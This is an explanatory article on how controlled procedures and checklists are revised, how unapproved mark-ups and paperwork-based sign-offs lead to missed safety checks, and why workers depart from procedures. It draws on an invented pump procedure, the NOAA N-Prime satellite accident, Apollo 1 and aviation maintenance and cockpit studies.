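# Document control and unauthorised field changes to safety-critical procedures and checklists

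## What a controlled procedure is and what counts as an unauthorised change

Document control is how an organisation makes sure that people doing hazardous work use the current, approved version of a procedure, and that someone with the right authority reviews any change before anyone works to it. Nuclear plants, spacecraft builders and medical device makers practise it, usually as part of a wider quality management system. Developers of advanced AI models depend on similar documents: evaluation procedures, which set out how to test a model, and release checklists, which list the tests, reviews and approvals a model needs before release.

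A procedure is a written set of instructions for a task. It becomes a controlled document when the organisation manages and records its approval, revision, distribution and withdrawal. Each numbered, approved version is a revision, and a new revision replaces the one before it. A controlled copy is one that the issuer tracks and replaces when the document changes. Any other copy, such as a photocopy in a toolbox or a file on someone's desktop, is uncontrolled and may become out of date when a new revision is issued.

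A plant with 4,000 to 6,000 procedures may process 200 to 300 changes to them every month, enough work for 12 to 21 full-time staff. These figures come from *Good practices with respect to the development and use of nuclear power* (1998), non-binding guidance for plant managers from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Some tasks, such as checking tools before use or working a manifold with only a few valves, need no procedure because a trained operator can do them on skill alone.

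### A sample procedure

The procedure below is an invented example, shorter than a real one, for isolating a cooling-water pump, which means cutting it off from electrical power and pressurised water so that a maintenance crew can open the casing safely.

OP-114: Isolation of cooling-water pump P-2. Revision 4. Continuous use.

| Step | Action | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check in the document register that Revision 4 is current. | Initials |
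| 2 | Check that standby pump P-1 is running. Stop P-2. | Initials |
| 3 | Open the breaker for P-2. Lock it open and hang a tag. | Initials |
| 4 | Close discharge valve V-22, then suction valve V-21. Lock both shut. | Initials |
| 5 | Open drain valve V-23 until gauge PG-5 reads zero. Close V-23 and wait ten minutes. Read PG-5. The reading must be 0.2 bar or less. | Reading and initials |
| 6 | A second operator, who took no part in steps 3 and 4, checks the breaker, both valves and their locks. | Second operator's initials and date |
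| 7 | HOLD. Do not continue until the shift supervisor has checked steps 1 to 6 and released the pump. | Supervisor's signature |
| 8 | Open V-23 and vent valve V-24. Leave both open and hand the pump to the maintenance crew. | Initials and time |

The revision number is in the title, and in step 1 the operator checks it against the register. Step 5 sets an acceptance limit of 0.2 bar. The ten-minute wait matters as much as the limit because, with the drain shut, water leaking past the closed valves slowly raises the pressure again, and an operator who reads the gauge after one minute may miss the leak.

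The initials in the right-hand column are sign-offs, which people use to confirm that they did a step or checked a condition. Step 6 is an independent verification, a check of the actual condition by someone who did not do the work. The second operator has to walk to the breaker and look at it, not just read the first operator's initials. The IAEA's example rules for procedure users require this second check if an error would have serious consequences, or if a mistake could leave equipment out of action with no later test to reveal it. Step 7 is a hold point, where work must stop until a named person or body has checked and released it.

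The intent of OP-114 consists of its purpose, its acceptance limit and its safety checks. Someone who wants to change the procedure in a hurry can use a quick field approval only if the change does not alter that intent.

"Continuous use" tells the operator how closely to work from the page. The IAEA describes three levels:

- Continuous use: the worker has the document at the job, reads each step before performing it and follows the written order. This level suits work that is complex, infrequent or directly important to nuclear safety.
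- Reference use: the document is available, though not necessarily in hand, and the worker consults it before starting and as often as the job requires. The work consists of small segments that a person can easily do from memory.
- Information use: the worker may do the task from memory and look things up as needed. All administrative procedures fall here.

### Approved changes, unauthorised changes and misuse

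Suppose engineers find that V-22 has begun to leak, but too slowly for a ten-minute wait to show it. The owner of OP-114 drafts a change to a thirty-minute wait, technical reviewers check the draft, and an authorised manager approves it. The document control office then issues Revision 5 as an approved revision and withdraws the controlled copies of Revision 4. The IAEA reports that some plants use the revision number to show how significant a change is. At these plants, a change of intent moves the document from Revision 5 to Revision 6 and gets a more rigorous review, while correcting a typing error or a wrong component label only moves it from 5a to 5b. The longer wait alters a safety check, so it would need a new whole number.

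Revisions take time, and work sometimes cannot wait. On a night when gauge PG-5 is broken, the operator stops at step 5 and calls the supervisor. The people whom the plant's rules authorise then approve a mark-up: for this job only, read a test gauge fitted at V-24 in place of PG-5. The limit and the ten-minute wait stay as they were. The result is an approved temporary change, a field change with a limited scope or life that gets its full review afterwards. (Nuclear regulators have detailed rules on who may approve one and how soon the review must follow.)

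A mark-up of this kind is called a redline, whether or not anyone has approved it. For example, the "redline version" of the medical-device standard ISO 13485, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2016), shows added text in green and removed text in red, and warns that it is not the official standard. A handwritten change can be authorised. Under the IAEA's example rules, an "on the spot change" may be handwritten or typed, and temporary or permanent. A change is unauthorised if the right people did not approve it before the operator acted on it.

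Suppose the operator crosses out "ten minutes" in step 5, writes "two minutes" and initials the margin, and nobody else reviews the change. This is an unauthorised field change, and it would still be one even if two minutes turned out to be enough. In this case the change also weakens the leak test, but the finished form still shows a reading within the limit and a full column of initials.

Writing "N/A" beside step 6 because the second operator is busy elsewhere has a similar effect. The IAEA's example rules allow workers to mark a step as not applicable only if the step is not essential to the purpose of the job, omitting it does not breach a stated precaution or the plant's technical specifications (its formal operating limits), and the supervisor agrees beforehand, with the reason recorded. A colleague's absence meets none of these conditions. By contrast, an operator who writes 0.3 in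 the reading column and then sees that the gauge shows 0.1 can correct the record without changing the instruction. Under the same rules, the operator strikes out the error with a single line, then initials and dates the correction.

An unauthorised change can also be made to a procedure's electronic master file. If anyone on the plant's network can edit the master file of OP-114, one unapproved edit reaches every later user. The IAEA warned of this in 1998, as plants moved their documents onto local networks, and advised read-only access for everyone except an authorised person or group.

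Misuse is a separate problem, because the document stays exactly as the reviewers approved it. It takes several forms on the pump job:

- An operator who has isolated P-2 many times does it from memory and fills in the initials afterwards.
- Another closes V-21 before V-22. If the discharge side then leaks backwards, pressure can build up in the casing and in suction pipework that may not be built for it.
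- A third uses a copy of Revision 3 from a locker. Revision 3 allowed 0.5 bar. The gauge shows 0.4, and the operator signs in good faith.

The third case is the hardest to detect afterwards, because the form has no crossings-out and the operator followed every line of it. Working from memory is harder to classify, because whether it is allowed depends on the procedure's level of use. It breaks the rules for OP-114 but would be normal for an information-use procedure. The IAEA says that even then the worker remains responsible for doing the job according to the latest approved revision.

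Some actions that a procedure does not mention are also a matter of ordinary skill and do not count as departures from it. The IAEA gives the example of a step for opening a valve to vent a line that omits the need to remove the pipe cap first. The operator may remove the cap and continue. If the step names the wrong valve, or the steps are in an order that cannot work, the operator may not rely on ordinary skill to correct it, because an error in the instruction requires a procedure change.

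### How a checklist differs from a procedure

A checklist confirms that steps were done but seldom says how to do them. One for the pump might read: breaker locked open; valves locked shut; residual pressure within limit; second check complete; supervisor's release obtained. A person who knows OP-114 can use these five lines to make sure that nothing is missing, but someone unfamiliar with it could tick "residual pressure within limit" after a glance at the gauge, without knowing that the test needs a ten-minute wait. What a tick means therefore depends on a procedure or on training, and a change to the procedure can alter that meaning without any change to the checklist's wording.

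In practice, documents often mix the two. The IAEA describes "detailed checklist type procedures", which combine instructions with boxes to tick, and recommends them for work such as a functional test of a plant's protection system. It considers them necessary for consistent work but warns that they draw attention to the individual step and away from the task as a whole, and can lead to "blind compliance". To counter this, it recommends a self-checking habit called STAR (stop, think, act, review), but it gives no measurements of how well the habit works.

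### What the main rules require

The basic text for US nuclear plants is *10 C.F.R. Appendix B to Part 50*, a federal regulation in which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lists 18 quality assurance criteria. They include Criterion V, "Instructions, Procedures, and Drawings", and Criterion VI, "Document Control". Under Criterion V, the plant must prescribe activities affecting quality in documented instructions, procedures or drawings "of a type appropriate to the circumstances". These documents must include appropriate acceptance criteria, in numbers or words, such as the 0.2 bar limit in OP-114, and people must follow them when doing the work. An operator who isolates P-2 out of order therefore breaches Criterion V, even if the document itself is unchanged.

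Criterion VI governs the documents themselves. The NRC's *§ 72.152 Document control* sets a parallel rule for the storage of spent nuclear fuel. The licensee must control the issue of documents that prescribe activities affecting quality, and of changes to those documents. It must ensure that both are "reviewed for adequacy, approved for release by authorized personnel", and distributed to and used at the place where the work is done. Changes need their own review and approval, and the rule makes no exception for small or handwritten ones.

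ISO 9001 is a general standard for quality management in any industry. *ISO 9001:2026*, from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), reports that more than one million organisations in 189 countries use the standard. It is not a law, but customers and contracts often require it. Clause 7.5 uses the term "documented information" for both documents, which tell people what to do, and records, which show what they did. A blank OP-114 is a document that becomes a record once someone fills in the initials and readings.

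According to guidance from ISO (2019) on the 2015 edition, the standard does not specifically require work instructions or operating procedures, and the right amount of documentation depends on an organisation's size, the complexity of its processes and the competence of its people. Where an organisation has such documents, clause 7.5 applies. Auditor Training Online's *Explaining ISO 9001 Clause 7.5.3 Control of Documented Information* quotes the main requirements from that edition. Documented information must be "available and suitable for use where and when it is needed" and adequately protected, for instance from improper use. The organisation must address, as applicable, distribution and access, storage, control of changes, and retention and disposal. Documents from outside the organisation, which would include the pump maker's manual, must also be controlled, and records must be protected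 from unintended alteration.

A new edition has just replaced that text. ISO set its publication for 16 September 2026 (Brunato, *ISO 9001:2026 to be Published on September 16, 2026*), and ANSI describes the core framework as unchanged. According to *What's Changing in ISO 9001:2026* (2026), by the consultancy Omnex, the final draft replaces the requirement to "maintain" procedures as documented information with a requirement that they "be available" as such. Records must be available as evidence. The draft also adds duties to communicate a change, evaluate its effectiveness and review the results after implementation.

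Companies that make medical devices for the US market must comply with the *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which took effect on 2 February 2026. It amends Part 820 of Title 21 of the federal regulations and incorporates ISO 13485:2016 by reference, which gives the standard legal force without reprinting it. The FDA's questions and answers on the QMSR describe the new requirements, taken as a whole, as substantially similar to the old ones. However, FDA inspectors may now read a company's internal audit reports, which the old rule exempted. The regulation incorporates only the 2016 edition of the standard. If ISO revises it, the FDA will assess the new edition and, if it sees fit, amend the regulation through rulemaking.

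Clause 4.2.4 of ISO 13485 covers the control of documents. According to a compliance guide by ISO 13485 Expert, it requires a company to approve documents before issue, review and re-approve them when they change, identify changes and the current revision, keep the relevant versions available at the point of use, and keep them legible. The company must also "prevent the unintended use of obsolete documents and apply suitable identification to them", as quoted by the software vendor Grand Avenue.

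The nuclear, general and medical-device rules all require approval before issue, availability where people do the work, and control of changes. They differ in how directly they address old copies. ISO 13485, the medical-device standard, is the only one that explicitly requires the organisation to guard against obsolete documents. The NRC's storage rule and the quoted parts of ISO 9001 cover them indirectly, through version control and the duty to have the approved version in use at the workplace. The copy of Revision 3 in the locker would be a failure under any of these rules.

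## How a marked-up procedure leads to a skipped check: the NOAA N-Prime satellite

On 6 September 2003, the weather satellite NOAA N-Prime slid off a cart at a Lockheed Martin factory in Sunnyvale, California, and fell about three feet to the floor. Lockheed Martin was building it for the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) under a contract that NASA managed, and NASA had already spent about $223 million on it. The fall injured nobody but badly damaged the satellite. The cart was missing 24 bolts, although three people had signed a procedure step to confirm that it was ready.

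NASA appointed an investigation board three days later. The board's final report, *NOAA N-PRIME Mishap Investigation* (2004), covers the handwritten changes to the paperwork and the check the crew missed. NASA removed the subsections on redline use and procedure approval from the public version as proprietary information, so the wording of the redlines is not public.

### Planning the job

The crew had to remove the Microwave Humidity Sounder and refit it with shims (thin spacers). To reach the instrument, they had to lift the satellite onto a turnover cart and tilt it from vertical to horizontal. The satellite stands on an adapter plate, which 24 bolts hold to the cart.

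The NOAA programme shared the cart with a military weather satellite programme in the same building. On 27 August, the day after a NOAA crew finished with the cart, the military programme's technicians began to refit it for their own spacecraft and removed those bolts. They then noticed a red tag warning of a faulty jack, decided it would be easier to repair their own cart, and left the adapter plate on this one unbolted. They did not tell the NOAA crew, and company rules did not require them to, because each team had to verify the cart for itself before every use. The missing bolts could go unnoticed if the next crew skipped that check.

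Managers had planned the lift for Wednesday 10 September, but a problem with another satellite left a gap in the schedule and they moved the job forward to Saturday the 6th. They first called for mechanical technicians on Thursday, and some of the crew learned only as they finished work on Friday that they would be working on Saturday. The responsible test engineer, who was in charge of the operation, had asked technicians to work on the satellite without approved paperwork. The lead technician who usually set up the cart for him objected and did not work on Saturday. The test engineer had been involved in eight earlier cart set-ups but had always relied on that technician to do them.

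Lockheed Martin used operations orders for detailed instructions that a crew would not repeat often, and technical instructions for those it would. For Saturday's job, staff handwrote one instruction in the satellite's log of operations, which sets out the order of activities. They also added four redlined steps to the technical instruction for installing and removing the instrument. These steps broke the company's redline rules, but the test engineer and a quality engineer approved them.

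The board's two descriptions of this approval are hard to reconcile. In its account of the planning, it wrote that staff had redlined critical steps "without the prescribed review and approval". In its findings, it wrote that the rewritten procedure had gone through the appropriate channels. Perhaps the usual people signed, but without the fuller review that the rules required for such a change. The board found that nobody had done a hazard or safety analysis before the approval.

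### Saturday morning

The crew began preparing the cart soon after 6 a.m. They worked from the satellite's mechanical handling procedure, not the document with the four redlined steps. One step in the handling procedure was to "assure" the cart's configuration, and it referred to another section for the details without giving the section number.

That section required three sign-offs. The lead technician on duty signed that the crew had followed and performed every step. The test engineer signed that the crew had performed every step, and also signed for any bolt tightening that needed a witness. An inspector from Lockheed Martin's quality department signed that the crew had completed every step successfully.

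None of the three checked the bolts. The test engineer relied on paperwork from an earlier operation, and the lead technician signed without checking the cart himself. The inspector got a phone call at about 6:30 and entered the room at 6:42, when the preparations were almost complete. The procedure allowed him to verify a step after it was done, as long as it could still be verified, so he had time to delay the job and look at the cart. Instead, he stamped the step because he trusted the crew.

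Other people whom the procedures required were also absent:

- **Safety engineer.** The handling procedure listed one among the required personnel. The regular safety engineer was travelling, nobody contacted the alternate, and the crew's copy of the procedure has a note in the margin that Safety had not been notified.
- **Government inspector.** Every movement of the satellite was a mandatory inspection point, a hold point at which a government representative had to be present. The Defense Contract Management Agency normally sent someone, but an informal email agreement had relieved its staff of weekend work. The test engineer phoned a NASA quality representative at home instead. He gave a verbal go-ahead and arrived at 8:25, after the satellite had fallen.

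The board treated the phone call as an improper waiver, although it concluded that the representative did not know about the inspection point. It also accepted that his presence might not have prevented the accident. He had watched the turnover operation 20 to 25 times but had never seen anyone bolt the adapter plate to the cart, and the rules did not require a government witness for that part of the work.

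The lift began at about 6:45. The crew wiped the mating surface with alcohol, passing over holes where bolt heads normally stick up, and nobody noticed the heads were missing. They then lowered the satellite and fixed it to the adapter plate with bolts in 44 of the joint's 88 holes. Aerospace crews commonly fill only half the holes for ground handling.

During this work, the technician supervisor, who was filling in as a technician, remarked that some bolt holes were empty. The test engineer dismissed the comment. The board thought he probably took it to mean the 44 holes the crew had left empty on purpose. The supervisor did not know the cart well enough to press the point, and the rest of the crew followed the engineer's lead. Crew members commented that the operation had never gone so smoothly, and the board attributed that smoothness to the missing bolt heads.

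The cart first turned the satellite while it was still upright, and friction held the loose plate in place. The cart then began to tilt the satellite, which slid off at about 7:28, when it was 13 degrees from vertical.

### How much the redlines contributed

Trade press coverage focused on the crew. Via Satellite's *NASA* (2004) reported that the board had "pointed the finger" at factory workers. This matches the proximate cause the board identified, the operations team's failure to follow the procedures for configuring the cart. But the board also listed preconditions, failures of supervision and organisational causes, and redlining appears in all three categories.

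The connection between the redlines and the missing bolts is indirect. The cart check remained in print, in a different document from the four redlined steps, and no published evidence shows that a redline deleted or weakened it. The board argued that the redlines made the whole job harder to follow. The crew had to jump between steps in a sequence nobody had practised, and the board considered this, together with the poorly written procedure, a precondition for the test engineer's errors.

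One of the removed subsections is titled "Redline Use to Create New Procedure", which suggests that the redlines joined parts of existing instructions into a new operation. This would explain why the board called the procedure "heavily redlined", though four steps may seem too few for that description, and why it described redlining on this scale as unprecedented.

The board also faulted the printed procedure, which did not explain how to "assure" the cart and did not specify a visual inspection. Elsewhere, though, the board wrote that the procedures required physical and visual verification. NASA withheld the text of the relevant section because of export controls, so outsiders cannot check which statement is correct. According to the board, the engineer also went against his on-the-job training when he decided to rely on old paperwork.

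The rush makes it difficult to say how much the redlines mattered. When managers moved the job forward, staff had three days or less to prepare the instructions. The rush also led to the dispute that kept the usual lead technician away, and meant the inspector learned of the job after the crew had started. The crew might well have missed the bolts even with a clean procedure. The board found that on earlier jobs, people at the factory had signed for work they had not seen, and that supervisors had routinely allowed the misuse of redlines. The accident is good evidence that these habits occurred together, but not of how much redlining alone contributed.

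The crew also made changes without marking them in the procedure. The replacement jack was too weak to move the cart with a satellite on it, so they slid the cart under the hanging satellite instead of moving the satellite over the cart by crane, as the procedure required. A new lifting sling needed fewer people than the seven technicians listed in the procedure, and nobody corrected the number. No procedure covered the upright rotation. The board did not think any of these changes caused the fall and treated them as signs of poor discipline. It added, though, that a smaller crew meant fewer people who might have spotted the problem.

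The board made three recommendations about redlines to Lockheed Martin:

- Clarify when a redline is appropriate.
- Do not develop a new procedure as a redline.
- Have someone other than the people doing or witnessing the work review a redline before sign-off.

The third recommendation would prevent what happened on this job, where the test engineer had approved redlines for an operation that he would run himself. The board also recommended that procedures define "assure" and "verify", that repeatable procedures have a sign-off for each step, and that the company ban sign-offs by people without personal knowledge of the work. Waiving a quality, safety or government sign-off would require the project office's permission. These recommendations are the board's judgements about what would have helped, and it did not test them.

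### Seven routes from a mark-up to a missed check

A mark-up can lead to a missed check in at least seven ways. The table illustrates each with OP-114, the invented pump procedure, and compares it with the N-Prime accident.

| Route | Example with OP-114 | At N-Prime in 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| The new step has no sign-off | The operator writes in "fit test gauge at V-24" but leaves no space for initials, so nobody has to confirm that the gauge is there. | Unknown, because the wording is not public |
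| Reviewers who would have added a check never see the change | The supervisor approves a shorter wait without asking the engineer who knows that V-22 leaks slowly. | Partly: the approval came without a safety analysis |
| Nobody calls the people named in the original | A mark-up sends the crew from step 5 straight to step 8, past the second operator and the supervisor. | Required people were absent, but no known redline removed them |
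| The order or the cross-references break | Someone inserts a step after step 2 and renumbers the rest. The hold point still covers "steps 1 to 6", which no longer include the second operator's check. | Yes: the crew had to jump between steps |
| A signature attests to paperwork, not to the hardware | The second operator reads the first operator's initials and signs without walking to the breaker. | Yes |
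| The mark-up goes missing | One crew writes in a thirty-minute wait because V-22 leaks. The next crew gets a clean Revision 4 and waits ten minutes. | No evidence |
| Someone copies the mark-up into the next job | An operator copies last month's "two minutes" onto a new form, and the short wait becomes normal. | No evidence, but a related problem damaged the same satellite in 2007 |

N-Prime is only a partial parallel. The alcohol wipe and the upright rotation were standard practice, but neither was in the written procedure, so neither had a sign-off. During the wipe, the technicians' hands passed over the empty bolt holes. A written step to check for the bolt heads would have given them a reason to look, although this crew might have signed that step without looking too.

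The investigation of the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts during a launch-pad test on 27 January 1967, gives a clearer example of missing reviewers. Before such a test, engineers from NASA and its contractor, North American Aviation, listed the work that had to be finished first. The panel that examined the spacecraft's records for NASA's *Report of Apollo 204 Review Board* found that operations and engineering staff signed these constraints lists but quality control staff did not. Nobody had signed the summary sheets of two earlier tests as accepted, yet those tests were not on the constraints list for the fatal one, because the rules did not require anyone to list them. The panel concluded that quality control could not do its job without approving the list.

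Reviewers can also miss a change because of how the organisation has classified the work. A flow chart in NASA's Apollo 204 records shows safety staff identifying hazardous operations and formally approving any revision that affects them. Under this process, a test that nobody had classed as hazardous could be changed without their approval. According to the United States Senate's *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968), neither NASA nor the contractor had recognised the Apollo 1 test as hazardous, so they had not set adequate safety precautions. However, the main danger came from the test conditions, and a better review of late changes would not necessarily have removed it.

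At N-Prime, the requirements for a safety engineer and a government representative were both still in force. Some absences were due to late planning and others to habit. The board found that crews often worked without the required safety representative. A mark-up could also lead to an absence if it caused the crew to skip the step at which they would have called someone, but the published evidence does not show that this happened at N-Prime.

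The Apollo records panel found that a change to one document could break a cross-reference in another. After a repair, staff could close the discrepancy record with a note that the retest would take place during a later test. An "on-the-spot deviation", a change to a published test procedure, could then delete the retest from that later test. The closed record would still refer to a retest that was no longer in any procedure. The panel was describing what the rules allowed, which doesn't prove that anyone lost a retest this way.

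Even an approved revision can leave a crew unfamiliar with the order of work. In a congressional hearing transcript from NASA, Colonel Frank Borman, an astronaut on the Apollo 204 board, described a revision that added 209 pages to the test procedure. Much of the text was unchanged, because the typists had to replace a whole page to alter two or three lines. The board concluded that the revision had not contributed to the fire but had been issued too late for test staff to become adequately familiar with it. The N-Prime board had a similar concern about a sequence that the crew had never practised.

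N-Prime shows most directly how a check can be skipped when people sign off on the basis of paperwork, which can happen without a redline. Space Grant's *Learning From NASA Mishaps*, a presentation on accident prevention, lists the lead technician's stamp and the quality inspector's stamp as separate failed controls, but in practice they were hardly separate. The board attributed both signatures partly to confidence in the test engineer, who was himself relying on old paperwork. If that paperwork was out of date, all three signatures were wrong, and a fourth person signing on the same basis would not have made the check any more reliable.

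Apollo 1 had a related weakness. The room next to the spacecraft was too small, and its weight limit too low, for an inspector to be there just before the crew closed the hatch, so inspectors followed the work over the communications network. The records panel concluded that the inspectors could not verify those steps.

The available cases show how records disappear, but none shows a lost mark-up causing a missed check. At Sunnyvale, staff threw away the cart's red tags once they had dealt with each problem, so the next user had no history to consult. The Apollo panel catalogued about 12,000 documents and could not adequately account for three. One was a test preparation sheet, a type of document that authorised work on the spacecraft, but the panel judged none of the three relevant to the fire. Crews can also do work without creating a proper record, as when Boeing staff refitted an airliner's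 door plug without its retaining bolts, according to Flying's *NTSB Releases Final Report on Alaska Door Plug Failure*.

To keep redlines from being lost, the N-Prime handling procedure made the test engineer responsible for issuing change notices to incorporate them into the procedure. This helps a later crew only if someone has reviewed the redline properly. Otherwise, a bad one-off change becomes part of the standard text.

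Lockheed Martin repaired N-Prime after the first accident, and NASA published *Lessons Learned* from it in 2005. A second accident, on 14 April 2007, shows how approved mark-ups can carry over and build up. The satellite's search-and-rescue antenna sprang open while the crew was rotating the spacecraft, broke through a bracket and damaged part of an instrument.

The original procedure secured the antenna with a bolt and nut. According to NASA's *Procedure Devolvement over Time in a Seriesed Spacecraft Program* (2012), staff gradually changed the procedure as the available ground equipment changed, until it allowed them to tie the antenna down with cord, which then broke.

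The procedure for that day's work included another change. Sabelhaus, Clemons and Haqopian's *Investigation of the NOAA N' S Search and Rescue Antenna Inadvertent Deployment* reports that staff had added a counter-clockwise rotation before the usual clockwise one to look for a lost washer and a button from a thermal blanket. Lockheed Martin's material review board had reviewed and approved the change under its standard procedures. The cord held during the added rotation and broke during the usual one, so the timing alone does not show that the added rotation was to blame.

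The case shows a limit of reviewing changes one at a time. A reviewer who compares a new version only with the previous one may see a small adjustment and not notice that the procedure has gradually lost a protection its first version contained. This was not an unauthorised field change, however, and it is unclear from the public summaries whether the earlier changes began as redlines.

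## Why people depart from procedures, and how often

Investigators learned about the signatures and redlines at Sunnyvale because a satellite fell. Most departures from procedure cause no accident and leave a form that looks complete, so researchers cannot tell from accident reports how common they are and have to ask workers or watch them. The measurements below all come from aviation, and the newest uses data from flights observed up to early 2008.

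### What surveys and observers found

In *Safety management systems and safety culture in aircraft maintenance organisations*, McDonald, Corrigan and colleagues (2000) asked technicians at four European firms whether they had consulted the official maintenance manual for the task they had just finished, whether they had followed it, and if not, why not. Of 286 technicians, 34% said they had not followed the official procedure. The figure ranged from 30% to 47% across the four firms, but the differences were not statistically significant.

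A departure here means any difference the technician saw between the official method and how they did one recent job. The published results do not separate a harmless change of order from a missed safety check. Technicians were asked straight after the job, so they had little time to forget, but some may have kept quiet about a departure or not known that they had made one.

Hobbs and Williamson's *Aircraft Maintenance Safety Survey* reports on a larger survey that covers a longer period. In 1998, Australia's air safety investigators sent a questionnaire to about 4,600 licensed aircraft maintenance engineers, and 1,359 (about 29%) replied. For each of 48 shortcuts and mistakes, they marked how often they had done it in the last year or so, on a scale from "never" to "very often". The table gives the answers most closely related to procedures and checks, with percentages rounded. The remaining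 respondents for each item marked it as not relevant to their work.

| In the last year or so, how often have you ... | Never | Very rarely or occasionally | Often or very often |
|---|---|---|---|
| not referred to the manual on a familiar job | 8% | 52% | 40% |
| not referred to the manual on an unfamiliar job | 65% | 34% | 1% |
| done a job a better way than the manual's | 18% | 71% | 10% |
| not used the checklist when starting an engine | 31% | 31% | 21% |
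| signed for someone else's job without checking it | 40% | 47% | 11% |
| signed off a task before it was complete | 66% | 31% | 2% |
| skipped a required functional check or engine run for lack of time | 66% | 29% | 2% |

The figure in the top row is the most striking but perhaps the least worrying, because an engineer who works without the manual may still do every step correctly from memory. The lower rows describe missed checks. More than half of these engineers had signed for a colleague's work without looking at it, as the lead technician and the inspector did at Sunnyvale, and nearly a third had skipped a required test because time was short.

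Hobbs and Williamson designed the scale to collect general impressions, so it cannot give a rate per job. The response rate was also low, and the engineers who replied may have been more careful or more frustrated than those who did not. One result suggests that shortcuts matter for safety. Engineers who had been involved in an airworthiness problem during the year tended to report more shortcuts than average, but an average number of memory lapses and mistakes. If they had simply been more willing to confess, they would probably have reported more lapses too.

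Observation avoids the problem of honesty, though people may behave better with a stranger in the room. For Dismukes and Berman (2010), in *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, Ben Berman, himself an airline pilot, sat behind the crew on 60 ordinary flights at three airlines. He noted every difference he could see between the crew's actions and the airline's manual, however small, including those that circumstances may have forced on the pilots. He recorded 899, an average of 15 per flight, of which 194 concerned checklists. They fell into six groups:

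- In 48 cases a pilot used the checklist as a list of things to do. At these airlines the pilot should first set the controls from memory in a fixed order, then use the checklist to confirm the most important ones. Skipping the first pass removes one of two looks at each item, and leaves out whatever the checklist does not cover.
- In 43 cases a pilot gave the response without looking first, or answered that an item was set when it was not.
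- In 42 cases a pilot left out an item, gave an incomplete or wrongly worded answer, or did not announce that the checklist was complete.
- In 31 cases a pilot started the checklist at a bad moment, for example while the aircraft was taxiing up to a runway intersection.
- In 17 cases a pilot recited the checklist from memory.
- In 13 cases a pilot forgot to call for the checklist, although the other pilot suggested it in ten of them.

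Dismukes and Berman avoid the word "error" for these events because some departures may have been appropriate, and Berman usually could not tell whether a pilot had meant to depart. They estimate that crews deviated on well under 1% of opportunities, since one airline's ten checklists contained 197 items and crews could deviate on each item in several ways. That estimate depends on how one counts opportunities. If the average of 3.2 checklist deviations per flight applied to those 197 items, the rate per item would be about 1.6%.

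The number of deviations per flight ranged from one to 38. Crews who made many before take-off tended to make many afterwards (a correlation of 0.54), which suggests that some crews habitually deviated more than others. There was only one observer, so nobody could check how consistently he noticed deviations.

The figures of 34%, 92% and 1% can't be compared directly because the rate depends on what is counted. Suppose every technician in a hangar does 20 tasks a week, each with 30 steps, and departs from the procedure at one step a week. A questionnaire about the past year would find that 100% of them had departed from procedure. A survey of tasks just finished would find departures in 5%, and an observer counting steps would find them in less than 0.2%. Observers' results also depend on their threshold for recording something. Dismukes and Berman cite a study by Klinect and colleagues (1999),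 whose observers counted 1.84 errors per flight on 314 flights, about an eighth of Berman's figure.

### The reasons people give

Some departures stem from problems with the document itself. In the Australian survey, 94% of engineers had been misled by confusing documentation at least once in the year, and a third had adjusted a system incorrectly because the instructions were unclear. In the European study, technicians who consulted the manual but did not follow it were more likely than others to say that the task card or the necessary steps were unclear, or that they had guessed. Berman saw a milder version in the cockpit, where one airline's descent checklist was meant to confirm settings already made, but most crews used it to make them. Dismukes and Berman took this as a sign that the prescribed method might not suit real flight conditions.

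A procedure can also be correct and clear but slow. The most common explanations McDonald and colleagues heard were that there was an easier way (45%) or a quicker way (43%). Managers at these firms told the researchers that technicians should follow procedures exactly, yet often admitted that production would face huge delays if everyone did. A technician who hears both messages may reasonably conclude that nobody expects full compliance.

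Engineers who lack the right equipment have less choice about whether to follow a procedure. Nine in ten of the Australian engineers had done a job without the correct tool during the year, and 18% did so often or very often. Hobbs and Williamson analysed 610 incidents that respondents described and found that procedure shortcuts were associated with pressure or a lack of equipment. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *ATSB Survey of Licenced Aircraft Maintenance Engineers in Australia* (2001), shortcuts made up 16% of the errors and other events behind these incidents. Memory lapses were the only type of human error that was more common.

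Respondents named pressure more often than any other factor, in 21% of airline incidents and 23% of the rest. The rushed schedule at N-Prime fits this pattern. But pressure is an easy explanation to offer afterwards, and the cockpit study gives it less support. Crews on the 15 flights that were running late did not deviate significantly more than the others, although 15 flights are too few to rule out an effect. Crews who had never flown together averaged 22 deviations per flight, compared with 14 for those who had, but this difference was only marginally significant, with just eight flights in the first group.

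People also skip steps that never seem to make a difference. As an airliner approaches its assigned altitude, one pilot must call out that there are 1,000 feet to go. A few seconds later, a chime sounds automatically. Dismukes and Berman estimate that crews missed the call, or made it only after the chime, about a third of the time. On almost every flight this has no effect, because the autopilot levels the aircraft anyway. The call matters on the rare flight when someone has set the automation wrongly and no chime sounds. More generally, when Dismukes and Berman traced what followed 518 deviations on 31 of the flights, they found no visible effect in 89% of cases, so a pilot learning from experience alone would conclude that most of these steps are unnecessary. About 9% of the deviations left the aircraft in a state the crew had to correct, such as a wrong speed or a badly set system.

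The last common reason is that the official change takes longer than the job. Neither survey gives a figure for this, but McDonald and colleagues describe conditions that would make it likely. All four firms had a system for technicians to report problems with the way work was organised, and none worked as intended. Two systems had more reports than they could handle, and technicians waited a long time for an answer. At a third firm, technicians reported little, possibly because they expected to be blamed for raising a problem. The researchers found that firms corrected technical faults in aircraft and documents readily enough, but reports about staffing, planning and working practice seldom led to a change.

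Fear of blame can lead people to hide a departure even from those who would want to fix its cause. In the Australian survey, 63% of engineers had corrected a colleague's error without recording it, to keep the colleague out of trouble. The correction makes the aircraft safer, but if a confusing instruction caused the error, the next person to use it will get no warning.

### How a local change becomes the custom

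A departure can spread until a whole group treats it as normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing seven people. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. On earlier flights, engineers had found that hot gas was causing damage to the rings that the design did not allow for. They analysed the damage, concluded that enough safety margin remained, and recommended flying again. When similar damage came back, they compared it with what they had already accepted, so each flight made it easier to recommend the next.

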